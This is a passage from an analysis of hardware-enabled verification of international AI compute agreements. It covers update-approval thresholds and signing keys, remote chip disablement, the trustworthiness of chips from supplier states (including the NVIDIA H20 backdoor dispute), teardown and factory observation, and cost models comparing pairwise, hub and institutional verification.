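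Three of the original five can admit F even if the other two object. More worryingly, the same three could remove the other two, since Petrie and Aarne's design lets an update change who can approve later updates. A higher threshold for membership changes would prevent this, as long as lowering that threshold required the same higher number of signatures. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different changes, such as a supermajority for whole-system updates and a smaller majority for adjusting a setting within a fixed range.

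Every chip then has to install the new list of signers, and until it does, it will still accept signatures from three of the old five. Alternatively, the members can hold shares of a single private key and issue new shares to six states without changing anything on the chips. But three of the original five could still sign with their old shares unless they had actually destroyed them.

Most new partners would not need a key of their own. If each of the forty-two states held a key and two-thirds of them had to sign, any twenty-eight could act, so the forty hosts could easily outvote the two powers. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver. The chips would then need only three public keys, one for each power and one for the hosts as a group. A forty-third state could join that group without any change to the chips. But the group would have to agree on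 when to use its signature, and agreement is unlikely to get easier as the group grows.

### The case for a device as the third party

In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed FlexHEG as a substitute for "the missing trusted third party". They meant an inspector whom all the major powers would trust to see their secret AI work and perhaps to enforce the rules.

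A device has some advantages over a human inspector, who can take a bribe or remember a secret. A program whose code everyone has read should do the same thing on every chip. The chip's owner could build the firmware from the published source code, review everything the device sends out, and run it at a site with no internet connection. All this depends on the hardware being sound, with no manufacturer's backdoor. If it is, the argument that a device would protect secrets is persuasive.

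It is less persuasive about the rules, because somebody still has to write them. David Dalrymple's original FlexHEG idea addressed this by having the rules restrict future rules, so that no later update could, for example, make chips report to an authority. By 2025, Petrie and colleagues had concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least in early versions. It would require a formal language with exact definitions of terms such as "backdoor", and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could ever correct. Even then, the people who set the rules might not choose to limit their own power to change them.

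A simpler restriction would be to let owners decline updates. Owners would then install only the updates that gave them more freedom, so the rules could loosen but never tighten. Aarne and Petrie think this might suit an agreement that began with very strict rules after a major incident. This restriction would be a poor way to respond to a newly discovered danger.

### Mutual vetoes and expiring rules

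Aarne and Petrie therefore focus mainly on who approves updates. In their basic design, a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign every change to the rules. Each update expires after perhaps three months, and a chip stops working if its owner has not installed a newer one by then. If the approvers cannot agree on a new update, a majority can extend the old one.

Giving every approver a veto makes it hard for one group to use the rules for its own political ends. It also lets the approver most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules can be, and agreement takes longer with more approvers. The expiry date forces everyone to update. Without it, a state could quietly wait until the others had installed a stricter rule and then be the only one able to break it. Shorter expiry periods bring in new rules sooner but create more work for operators.

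The extension option is meant to prevent blackmail. Aarne and Petrie imagine a state that has secretly learned to bypass the restrictions on its own chips. If every update needed its signature and extensions were impossible, that state could refuse to sign, and everyone else's chips would shut down. But if one approver could extend an update alone, it could publicly agree to a stricter rule while secretly keeping the old one in force in some of its data centres. Requiring a majority to approve extensions makes this harder, but with only three approvers, two could withhold the extension and make demands of the third.

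Another remedy would be to keep each state's signing key inside a secure processor that numbered every signature, so that the state could not approve two conflicting updates. The details still need research. Proving that it has *not* signed something is also hard for a state, and Petrie and Aarne think it would probably require evidence from every device that contains the state's key.

A stronger form of mutual veto would let each bloc disable much of the other's AI computing by withholding licences. Aarne and Petrie don't expect blocs to do this regularly. The point would be to give a state that was falling behind some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. A narrower version, covering only training runs that went beyond existing systems, would be harder to build.

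When Ansari reviewed multi-party approval of training runs, nobody had built a prototype or settled how to manage the keys, what to do if a signatory failed to respond, or how to choose the signatories. The last two problems are as much political as technical.

### When rules or keys have to change

The 2024 proposal by Petrie and colleagues listed stolen keys, deleted keys and faulty updates among its open questions. Some of these have partial technical answers. In *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* (2019), each key holder prepares a replacement key in advance and keeps it out of use. If somebody steals the current key, the holder can switch to the replacement, which the thief has had little chance to attack. A state could recover this way without anyone's permission, unless it had lost both keys.

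Otherwise the other members have to take part. *A Decentralized Dynamic PKI based on Blockchain* (2020) describes a way to manage public keys without a central authority. Replacing a key in that system requires a set number of participants to agree both to revoke the old key and to enroll the new one.

Suppose there is a coup in C, and two rival governments each say that the other has stolen C's key. The remaining members have to decide whose replacement to accept, and they can't settle that by checking signatures. Under a three-of-five rule, they could manage without C for a while. If every approver had a veto, nobody could change the rules until the members had settled the question. A firmware flaw would raise similar difficulties, because somebody would have to write the repair and others review it, quickly if the flaw could hide a violation.

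One view is that a few states could handle all this with a written procedure. *Strong Federations* (2016) describes one for a blockchain that its members run together. An outside auditor may review a proposed update. Each member signs it, and once a supermajority has signed, one party packages the update with the signatures. Every member checks the package before installing it. The packaging party could delay the update but not alter it without invalidating the signatures. Five governments could presumably do the same with an office in each capital and no joint staff.

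The workload would depend on the number of signers. If each signer did its own review of every quarterly update, five states would carry out 20 reviews a year and 42 would carry out 168. Hosts without keys would add no reviews, so the workload could stay small as the membership grew, as long as most members accepted decisions they had no part in.

The opposing view is that this procedure is already a small institution, because it has members, a voting rule and a way to admit newcomers, and its decisions affect hardware in other countries. It would count as a regime in Keohane's sense. Ammann, who helped write the FlexHEG proposal, and Hastings-Woodhouse suggest in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (2025) that the signers could be representatives to a body like the IAEA. Petrie and colleagues also expect a central body.

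Much of this disagreement is about what to call an institution. A written procedure among a few states seems adequate for planned updates, but less so for coups, disputed keys and emergency repairs. Five states that often had to meet about these problems would probably end up hiring a secretariat. A FlexHEG device could replace an inspector who has to see a state's secrets, which would be valuable, but people would still have to decide the rules.

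### Switching off another country's chips

Remote disablement raises the most serious political objection. A country that imports its chips would depend on somebody abroad to keep them running. Ansari calls this a single point of geopolitical leverage that many states will find unacceptable, because a few chip-producing states, led by the United States, would control it. The IAEA can report that a state has broken the rules, but it cannot switch off a reactor.

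Ansari's evidence for this resistance comes from other researchers, not from governments, but the resistance is easy to believe. Even supporters of the American Chip Security Act have stressed that the bill would not require a kill switch. Hosts would also have a lot of money at stake. Ansari cites a RAND licensing scheme under which a GPU with an expired licence would drop to 1% of its normal performance. If a host's 20,000 chips were worth $750 million and useful for about three years, each month without a licence would waste roughly $20 million of their value.

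Sharing the authority would reduce the risk. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough. With five such states, a chip would stop working only if all five refused, which would protect a host from one angry supplier. But each of the five could also keep its own chips running indefinitely, so the system would restrain the hosts but not the five states. If a licence needed all five signatures, any one of them could switch off everyone's chips, perhaps by accident.

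Chips could also fall back on a baseline ruleset when a licence or update expired. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a bill of rights. The baseline might always allow small clusters, for example, or models that the authorities had already approved as safe. However, making the baseline impossible to revoke would also prevent anyone from reliably repairing a flaw in it.

The more complete answer is to leave out enforcement. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that states could see a binding international ruleset as a violation of their sovereignty. They conclude that the best way to avoid such intrusion is probably to use FlexHEG for verification, with no forced updates. The chip would sign statements about its work but would not block any work, and nobody abroad could switch it off. If a host declined to provide a statement, the other members would have to respond by ordinary means, such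 as abandoning their own limits.

This gives up the ability to prevent violations. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse argue that penalties may be useless after a catastrophe, so an effective system has to block prohibited work before it happens. Licences would also help when a host claims to have lost chips. If the other members could verify that nobody had renewed those chips' licences, they would have some assurance that the chips were not running in a secret data centre.

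Aarne and Petrie nevertheless think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable. In their model, a state values keeping the agreement at 1, winning an AI race at *W*, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If the state cheats first, the resulting race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*. If there is no catastrophe, the state wins with probability *p*. Cheating therefore has a lower expected value than keeping the agreement when *W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* is less than 1. If *W* is 1.5 and *d* is 10%, a state would gain from cheating only if *p* were above about 74%. If *W* is 2, the threshold falls to about 56%.

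Under a verification agreement, a state that detects cheating can drop its own limits immediately, which keeps the cheater's advantage small. Under enforced rules, the state's own chips would keep applying the limits while it looked for a way to remove them. The values in the model are guesses, but this difference holds regardless of them, provided that cheating is detected quickly and no single violation is decisive before the other side can react.

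Hosts would still face some pressure under a verification-only design. They could refuse a firmware repair, but verifiers might then stop accepting reports from the old version. In their 2024 proposal, Petrie and colleagues also suggested that updated devices could be set not to work with outdated ones, though they were unsure whether this would be a strong enough incentive. A supplier state could also stop selling new chips.

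Enforcement can also be voluntary. Petrie and colleagues describe binding commitments, in which a state locks its own chips into a rule for a fixed period. The state cannot remove the rule early, and others can verify that it is in place. Two states could make matching commitments and promise to renew them well before they expired, so each would have some warning if the other planned to stop. Of these designs, this one probably suits pairwise arrangements best, because a new partner would lock its own chips and no existing member would have to share control of its rules. All the members would still need to accept the firmware that held the lock and the hardware underneath it.

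## Whether rivals can trust hardware made by a chip-supplier state

Signed reports, location checks and limits that a state locks onto its own chips all work only if the hardware does nothing beyond what its designer says it does. The two powers can't take that for granted, because a government can pressure companies in its territory. A designer could build in a hidden function at its government's request, and checking signatures would not reveal it.

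### Two opposite fears

A state that imports chips fears that the supplier has hidden a way to spy on users or shut the chips down, while a state verifying a rival fears that the rival's own chips will sign false reports. Some features ease one fear but worsen the other. For example, if a chip accepts remote requests to report on its work, the verifier learns more, but the buyer may suspect that the same channel could carry other commands.

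| Designed in | Operating in | What the states fear |
|---|---|---|
| Power A | Power A | B fears that the chips will sign false reports |
| Power A | Power B | B fears surveillance or a shutdown, and A fears that B will extract the keys |
| Power A | A host state | The host fears surveillance or a shutdown, and B fears that the chips will hide work by A's companies |

The same fears arise if A and B swap roles. B's hardest task is to verify chips that A both designs and operates, because A's government can access the chips and influence their designer.

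The buyer's fear has a precedent. In 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines. The agencies rigged the machines so they could read customers' messages, and more than 120 countries bought from the company. The Soviet Union and China distrusted Crypto AG and never bought its machines, so the agencies mostly read the messages of other countries.

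### Why the design matters more than a single chip

Engineers describe a chip in a specialised programming language. Software converts the description into a layout, which is a map of every transistor and wire. The factory uses the layout to make the stencils for printing the circuits. A change at any of these stages appears in every chip made afterwards.

Anyone who tampers with finished chips has to repeat the work on each one. If that took ten hours of laboratory time per chip, 20,000 chips would keep about 114 people busy for a year. Changing the design takes the same work for one chip as for 800,000. It also breaks no seals, and inspectors can't find the change by comparing chips with one another, because all of them have it.

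A factory can sabotage a chip with a very small change. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker and colleagues showed how to sabotage a random number generator based on one of Intel's designs by altering only the chemical treatment of some existing transistors, without adding any transistors or wires. The output still passed standard tests of randomness, but an attacker who knew how the chip had been altered had to try only about 4 billion possibilities instead of 2¹²⁸. If a chip generated its signing key this way, its manufacturer could guess the key. Other researchers later found that an electron microscope can reveal such changes.

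The supplier takes a risk too, because anyone who finds the flaw in one chip has found it in all of them, and the company could then lose its foreign customers. This probably deters some schemes, though Crypto AG kept selling for decades.

Sabotage by a chip's factory is easier to detect than sabotage by its designer. NVIDIA designs its chips in the United States, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. If TSMC added a hidden function, the chips would differ from NVIDIA's layout, but if NVIDIA added one, it would be part of the layout, and an examiner would have to find it in the design itself.

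### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

NVIDIA designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with performance low enough to satisfy American export limits. The United States restricted it anyway in April 2025, then relented in July. On 31 July, about two weeks after NVIDIA announced it expected to resume sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20 and submit supporting documents. In its statement, the regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in advanced chips. It also said that, according to American AI experts, NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The statement included no technical evidence that the H20 had a backdoor.

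NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's website that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". He compared calls for a kill switch to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device that gave the government a way to read messages. The accusation was no easier to check than the denial, and a suspicious government would learn little from the denial because a company that had hidden a backdoor would presumably say the same.

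The Chip Security Act, which senators had introduced that May, gave Beijing some grounds for suspicion. The bill was mainly about location, but it also required officials to study other mechanisms, including ways to change how an illicitly acquired chip functions. The main requirement in the House committee's version, which Rehman quotes, is only to detect diversion, and supporters say the bill would not require a kill switch. But it may still leave a company free to install one, so a foreign buyer would still want to examine the chip.

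Chinese purchasing decisions since then are consistent with a real security concern, but also with a wish to protect Chinese chipmakers. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another NVIDIA chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. In December President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The Chinese government then held up the imports. In May 2026 NVIDIA's chief financial officer said the company had not yet earned anything from the H200 in China.

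In July Beijing loosened its limits on H200 purchases slightly, letting companies apply to buy the chips if they explained how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might stay below 200,000. The article gives cybersecurity and the growth of a domestic chip industry as Beijing's reasons for holding back. A week later an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By August ByteDance and Tencent had received 10,000 each (Moon, 2026, *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*, citing the Financial Times). Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000, but James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case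 import licenses*, reports that most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland.

Chinese officials would probably not have let in 20,000 H200s if they had been sure the chip contained a shutdown function, but they might have limited imports to help Huawei even if they had been sure it was safe. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) described the July decision as a way to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China continued to aim for self-sufficiency. The purchases are therefore weak evidence of whether anyone found a backdoor. They show that an unproven suspicion can help justify keeping a rival's chips out, even when companies badly want them.

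In November 2026 the United States showed that it could restrict Chinese companies' computing without a hidden switch in the chips. New rules limited their remote use of advanced NVIDIA chips in foreign data centres, mostly in South-East Asia. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, warned that losing this access could lengthen its major release cycles from six months to more than a year, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 spending from NVIDIA to Chinese suppliers. Tencent, which had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on NVIDIA chips, is considering moving up to half of its NVIDIA budget.

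Faisal reports that by early December NVIDIA had stopped selling licensed H200s and Congress was close to banning sales of the newer Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. NVIDIA was strengthening its ties to the American government. In IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), Huang calls American national security one of the company's "core priorities", and a new vice-president for intelligence and national security work will report directly to him. These ties may reassure Congress, but they will hardly make Chinese officials more willing to take NVIDIA's word for what its chips contain.

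### Publishing the design

One remedy is to build the root of trust from a design that anyone can read. OpenTitan, a project that Google helped start, publishes the design of a complete security chip. Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, is a smaller block that manufacturers can build into a larger processor. Ansari notes that Petrie and colleagues recommend such designs for FlexHEG's guarantee processor.

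Engineers from both powers could examine a published design for hidden functions and try to prove that the signing key cannot leave the protected area. They would pay for this once per version, no matter how many states used the design. But some parts usually remain closed because factories keep the details of their memory cells and other basic components secret. The circuit that supplies physical randomness often depends on such components, and a hidden weakness there could make the signing key easier to guess.

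A sound root of trust also doesn't make the rest of the chip trustworthy. If Caliptra sits inside a GPU whose other circuits are secret, it can protect the signing key and still sign a false count of operations supplied by those circuits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats thoroughly vetted open designs as work still to do, and lists getting them into leading AI chips as a separate challenge. Chipmakers would have to agree to use them, and a flaw that everyone missed in a shared design would affect both powers' chips at once.

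### Taking chips apart

A factory could depart from a published design. An examiner can check for this by choosing chips at random, removing their layers one at a time, photographing each with an electron microscope and comparing the images with the layout.

Puschner and colleagues tested this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). One team created 40 small differences between the layouts and the finished versions of four chips, with features from 90 down to 28 nanometres. The other team found 37 of them, missing three on the 28-nanometre chip, and raised about 500 false alarms among some 1.5 million standard cells, the small groups of transistors that make up a digital circuit.

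That is roughly one false alarm per 3,000 cells. A security processor with a million cells would produce about 330, which a laboratory could investigate. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so if each cell had ten, the same rate would produce more than 2.5 million false alarms, though much of a GPU is memory, whose regular pattern should be easier to check. The H100's features are also much finer than 28 nanometres. Teardown therefore looks practical for a small security processor but not yet for a whole AI chip.

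Even a perfect match doesn't prove that the chip follows the published design, because the design is written in code and the microscope shows a physical layout. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists checking the layout against the code as an open research problem. Today an examiner would have to rely on the designer's conversion from code to layout or repeat it with trusted software.

The examiner also has to destroy the chips. At about $37,500 each, the price implied by the smuggling case mentioned earlier, a sample of 300 would cost $11.25 million before any laboratory work. A sample that large is needed if the supplier altered only 1% of the chips. If it altered all of them, one chip would be enough, as long as the laboratory recognised the change. If the laboratory misses some changes at random, the examiner can compensate by testing a few more chips. But a larger sample won't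 help if one type of change is never visible under the microscope.

### Watching the factory

Observers could instead follow production from the layout to the finished chip, confirming that the factory made its stencils from the approved layout and that nobody switched the chips before they left the factory. This would protect against sabotage by the factory or in shipping, but it would not reveal a hidden function in the approved layout.

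Keeping one observation post staffed around the clock takes about five people, if each works 220 eight-hour days a year, so ten posts would need about fifty. The staffing cost depends on the number of factories, so a new host that buys from a factory already being observed adds no cost.

The main obstacle is getting inspectors into the factories. Chipmakers guard their production methods closely, and Taiwan would be reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors to TSMC. China would similarly object to Americans inside SMIC, its largest chip manufacturer. The United States and China might accept observers on a line that makes only small security processors, which can be made on older equipment with fewer secrets. AsiaOne reports that TSMC has generally been steering Chinese designers towards its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, so American and Chinese designers might both still be able to order such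 a processor there. Laboratories have shown that they can scan chips made at these process sizes fairly well.

### Checking the chip from outside

A separate device can check an AI chip without trusting the chip's own reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that both sides vet the network taps that read traffic between chips. The paper describes untrusted suppliers as a severe weakness of security features inside the chip, and for that reason supports using external devices that designers can build for security from the start. Features inside the chip could still eventually leave the smallest margin of error.

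Each power could build its own tap, with the two connected in series so that all traffic passes through both. Each would trust the readings from its own device. The owner of the data centre would control what left the building, to stop a rival's tap from sending out secrets. This doubles the number of devices, but the powers would not have to agree on a single manufacturer.

A device on the chip's only outside connection could also ease the buyer's fear by blocking secret messages and remote shutdown commands. It could not stop a chip from failing on a date its designer had set, because the chip would need no message to do so. An examiner would have to look inside the chip to rule that out.

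It is also uncertain how much a device outside the chip can learn. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. They used power consumption and network traffic, which an outside device can measure, but also data on processor and memory activity, which normally come from the chip itself and which a rigged chip could falsify. The 95% figure also comes from cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against an operator who disguises the work. According to Ansari, it is also still unclear how much performance is lost by sending all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3% covers only encryption on the fastest links.

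Verifiers could also re-run parts of a declared training run on chips from a different supplier. For a false result from American chips to pass a check on Chinese chips, both governments would have to rig their hardware in compatible ways. Different chips round numbers differently, so the results would not match exactly, and the verifiers would have to agree on how much difference to allow.

Finally, each side can write and run its own verifier. This costs little, and it removes the danger that a rival's software reports a failed check as a pass. But a verifier can establish only that the signature is valid and that the measurements match the reference values. If the chip signs false measurements that match those values, both sides' verifiers will accept them.

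### A detector that two states designed together

Arms-control specialists have dealt with a similar pair of fears. An inspector wants to measure a container's radiation to confirm that it holds a nuclear warhead, but a full measurement could reveal the warhead's design. The owner fears that the detector will leak secrets, and the inspector fears that the owner has rigged it to give the expected answer.

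From 2007 Britain and Norway worked on this problem in the UK–Norway Initiative. Their engineers jointly designed an information barrier, a detector that analyses the radiation internally and shows only a green or red light. They kept it simple and used inexpensive parts so both sides could understand every component. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played a nuclear-armed state and Britain played the non-nuclear state inspecting it. A cobalt source stood in for the warhead.

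Joint design does not prove that a particular box matches the drawings. Under the usual proposal, the owner supplies several identical boxes, and the inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take others home to dismantle. They can't take the one that measured the warhead, since it might still hold secrets. The same procedure would suit a network tap, which also could not leave the site once it had carried a company's AI model.

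The case is encouraging, but Britain and Norway are allies, and no real warhead was involved. The United States, Russia and the IAEA tried something closer to verification between rivals in the Trilateral Initiative, from 1996 to 2002. They developed prototype detectors with information barriers but never put the system into use on weapons material. An information barrier is also far simpler than an AI chip, so joint examination would work much better for a small external device than for a GPU.

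### Reusing an examination

Examiners do most of this work once per chip design or once per factory. If both powers have approved a chip, a third state using it could rely on their findings at almost no extra cost. The division below is inferred from what each remedy involves.

| Remedy | What the cost mainly grows with | What a later partner can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a published design | Design versions | The whole review |
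| Taking chips apart | Designs, and separately supplied batches | The laboratory's methods, and the result if its chips come from the same stock |
| Watching manufacture | Factories | All of it, if its chips come from an observed factory |
| External devices | Servers | The device's design and its examination |
| Separate verifiers | Verifying states | Most of the software, if it trusts the author |

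Reusing an examination requires trusting the first examiner to report what it found. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in a rival's chip might keep quiet and exploit it, particularly if many other countries use the chip. Approval from both powers is better evidence than approval from one, because each has an interest in exposing the other's backdoors. However, both could still approve a chip with a flaw that they had each found and hoped to use against third states.

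Teardown results are the hardest to reuse, because a supplier could send altered chips to just one country. Testing 300 chips in each of the forty hosts would destroy 12,000 chips worth $450 million. Instead, the supplier could pool all 800,000 chips, and examiners could test a single sample of 300 before any chips were assigned to hosts. Drawing each host's delivery at random would then stop the supplier from concentrating altered chips in one country. This would reduce the cost of destroyed chips to about $11 million, but the buyers would have to coordinate their orders.

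The saving also shrinks as the number of chip families grows. A host that used Huawei chips would add another manufacturer's public key, another source of reference values and revocation data, and probably another report format. Location-check operators would have to measure how quickly the new chips can sign, and network taps might need adapting to different connections. The chip design and the factory would then need their own examinations.

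Huawei is unlikely to be the only addition. AsiaOne reports that Tencent may spend more on chips from Enflame, Alibaba on chips from its own unit T-Head, and ByteDance on its own designs, while ByteDance continues to buy from Huawei and Cambricon. With NVIDIA, that makes six chip families, and the table counts the examinations needed for one generation of each.

| Who examines | One family | Six families |
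|---|---|---|
| The two powers | 2 | 12 |
| All forty-two states | 42 | 252 |

NVIDIA introduced Blackwell in late 2024 and planned to release its successor, Rubin, in the second half of 2026. If every chip family had a new generation every two years, the two powers would carry out six examinations a year between them. A forty-third state would add to this only if it brought a seventh family, which would require two more examinations per generation even if the state owned only a few hundred of the chips. The members could avoid some of these examinations by requiring every family to use the same external device, or by excluding families with too few chips to matter.

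So far, the number of chip families is growing. American restrictions and China's wish for self-sufficiency are pushing Chinese companies away from NVIDIA, though limited manufacturing capacity may slow the change. Two powers with largely separate chips would have less reason to fear a remote shutdown by the other, but they would have more hardware to examine before they could believe each other's reports.

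### Buying from one power while the other verifies

Suppose a developing state in South-East Asia buys 2,000 NVIDIA chips and agrees to let China verify them. It can admit Chinese inspectors to its data centre and give them the chips' public keys, but it can't show them NVIDIA's confidential designs or let them into TSMC's factory. If China wants more assurance than a valid signature provides, it needs help from an American company, and probably permission from the American government. The agreement between the two states then depends on the United States, which is not a party to it.

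The same difficulty would arise in reverse if American officials had to verify a host's Huawei chips. This would also be legally complicated, because BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could breach American export rules.

The host has little bargaining power in either case. *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 BIS announced a licence requirement for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing an "unacceptable risk of diversion". The requirement was meant to restrict Chinese developers, but data centres in all five countries now depend on American licences for new chips, and some stand to lose Chinese customers. Even a host that had examined every circuit in its existing chips could be unable to buy replacements.

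Small hosts would also struggle to do their own testing. If a supplier had altered 1% of a host's 2,000 chips, the host would have to destroy about 280 of them (14%) to have a 95% chance of finding an altered one. Buying half from each power would limit the damage if one stopped selling, but the host would need two sets of keys and examinations for the same number of chips.

A separate device that both powers had approved would probably serve such a host best. China could use it to check NVIDIA chips without seeing NVIDIA's designs, and the host could afford to dismantle a few spare devices, though it would need someone with the skill to examine them. Many of Crypto AG's customers did not notice what was wrong with their machines even though they could inspect them, so the host would be better off sending its spares to a laboratory outside both powers.

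## Comparing the cost of pairs, two hubs and an institution

A small host that relies on the two powers to examine its chips has little reason to check the other thirty-nine hosts. This suggests an arrangement somewhere between full pairing and an international body, in which the two powers check each other and all forty hosts, and the hosts check nobody. Each power would be a hub and have a separate agreement with every host.

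### A simple cost model

This comparison involves two powers and *m* other states. Each link costs *c* a year for staff, servers, travel and negotiation. An international body also costs *I* a year for managers, offices and laboratories, however many members it has. Two hubs need 2*m* links to the other states and one between themselves, or 2*m* + 1 in total. With forty hosts, the arrangements compare as follows.

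| Arrangement | Links | Yearly cost | Links added by one more host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pairing | 861 | 861*c* | 42 |
| Two hubs | 81 | 81*c* | 2 |
| Central body | 42 | 42*c* + *I* | 1 |

Two hubs cost less than the central body if 81*c* < 42*c* + *I*, which simplifies to 39*c* < *I*. By the same subtraction, full pairing costs less than the central body if 819*c* < *I*.

The figures for *c* and *I* are illustrative because Ansari's hardware review leaves out economic costs and the estimates from earlier sections cover only parts of the system. The next table uses $2 million a year for a link that depends mostly on people and $0.2 million a year for one that software mostly handles.

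| Cost per link | Two hubs beat a body whose fixed cost is above | Full pairing beats a body whose fixed cost is above |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $78 million | $1,638 million |
| $0.2 million | $7.8 million | $163.8 million |

A body with 300 staff, at $250,000 each including offices and travel, would have a fixed cost of $75 million a year. If each link cost $2 million a year, the body would cost $159 million a year, compared with $162 million for two hubs and $1,722 million for full pairing. If each link cost $0.2 million, the body would cost $83.4 million, two hubs $16.2 million and full pairing $172.2 million. Cheaper links favour pairs because the body's fixed cost stays the same, but full pairing would cost less than a body of this size only if each link cost less than about $92,000 a year.

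Moving from full pairing to two hubs removes 780 of the 861 links, or 91%, which saves slightly more than automation would by cutting the cost of each link tenfold. The powers could make this change today with human inspectors, and the number of links would then grow in proportion to the membership instead of its square. On cost alone, the argument that more members require an institution is therefore weak even without better chips, as long as the hosts agree to be checked without checking anyone themselves.

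The advantage that automation gives to hubs also depends on *I* staying the same while *c* falls. Two hubs are cheaper only if the body's fixed cost is more than the cost of 39 links. If software let the body manage with 30 staff instead of 300, its fixed cost would be $7.5 million, just under the $7.8 million threshold, and the body would be slightly cheaper again. Better software would reduce the number of people needed to read signed reports, but probably not the number needed to run laboratories and handle disagreements. Whether automation favours hubs or a body depends on how much of the body's work is running laboratories and handling disagreements.

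### Changing one assumption at a time

In the first row of the next table, each link costs $0.2 million and the body has a fixed cost of $75 million. Each later row has one change. All figures are in millions of dollars a year.

| Change | Full pairing | Two hubs | Central body |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 172.2 | 16.2 | 83.4 |
| Each verifier spends $20 million on its own software and reviews | 1,012.2 | 56.2 | 103.4 |
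| Verifiers examine six chip families | 2,062.2 | 106.2 | 128.4 |
| Verifiers examine nine chip families | 3,007.2 | 151.2 | 150.9 |
| Links still cost $2 million because people do most of the work | 1,722 | 162 | 159 |
| The body needs only 30 staff | 172.2 | 16.2 | 15.9 |

Fixed costs that verifiers share, such as a common firmware audit, are the same in every arrangement and don't affect the comparison. Fixed costs that each verifier pays separately do affect it, because two hubs pay them twice and forty-two states pay them forty-two times. Two hubs would still be cheaper than the body unless each power spent more than $67 million a year on work that a single body could do once. A second network of landmarks would cost far less than that, since the earlier estimates put a whole network at $12.5 million a year or less.

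The rows for chip families use the same two-year generations as before and a cost of $15 million per examination. Two hubs would each examine every generation once, while a body would do one examination for both powers. With nine families, this duplication is just enough to make the body cheaper. But if the powers didn't accept the body's findings and each repeated the examination, as rivals might, the body would save nothing.

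The cost of human work is most likely to change the result, because $0.2 million a link is optimistic. At an assumed $2,000 a day, the 110 inspection days estimated earlier for a host with ten data centres would cost $220,000 a year, and landmarks could add $75,000 to $375,000. A link might therefore cost $0.3 million to $0.6 million, excluding the cost of following up alarms. At that price, two hubs would still cost less than any institution with a fixed cost above $12 million to $23 million, but full pairing would cost less only than an institution costing at least $246 million.

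The outcome is closer with a smaller body. Suppose its fixed cost is $40 million, and automation cuts the machine cost of a $2 million link by 90% but leaves the human cost unchanged. The body then stays cheaper than two hubs if the human cost was more than about 46% of the original $2 million.

Differences between hosts affect the comparison only through the average cost of checking a host. A host with fifty sites costs more to check than a host with one, but two hubs pay each host's cost twice and a body pays it once. Differences between verifiers could matter more, because the body's checks might be more expensive if its staff had to satisfy every member at once. If a link to the body cost more than about 1.93 times as much as a link to a power, two hubs would be cheaper even if the body had no fixed cost.

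### The price of getting states to join

The model so far leaves out what it takes to persuade a host to accept monitoring. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, show why this can matter more than the number of links. A treaty that offers everyone the same terms has to be generous enough for the most reluctant state it is meant to include, so the other members receive more than they needed to join. Thompson and Verdier call this excess the member surplus. Separate deals avoid the surplus because each state gets only what it needs to join, but someone has to negotiate each one.

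Suppose thirty hosts would accept monitoring in return for benefits worth $1 million a year, and the other ten would want $10 million. A single standard offer that all forty would accept would have to give each host $10 million a year, or $400 million in total. Separate offers would cost $130 million. The $270 million saved is much larger than any cost difference between two hubs and the body in the table above. The powers could also offer every host $1 million and then negotiate extra terms with the ten reluctant ones. The benefits would still cost $130 million, but there would be eleven negotiations instead of forty.

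To show why separate deals are costly, Thompson and Verdier note that 100 countries would need 4,950 negotiations to deal with one another in pairs. But in their formal model, one founding state makes one deal with each member, so 100 members need only 100 deals. Their bilateral option is therefore a hub, and its costs grow much more slowly than if every pair of countries had to negotiate.

One of Thompson and Verdier's cases, foreign investment, resembles the situation chip attestation might create. Its rules consist mainly of bilateral treaties. Negotiators usually start from a standard text, and monitoring is easy because a company whose investment suffers notices immediately. However, Thompson and Verdier attribute the reliance on bilateral treaties to a large member surplus as well as to low transaction costs. Their model makes no prediction when both are low, so easy verification alone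 does not show that states would choose pairs.

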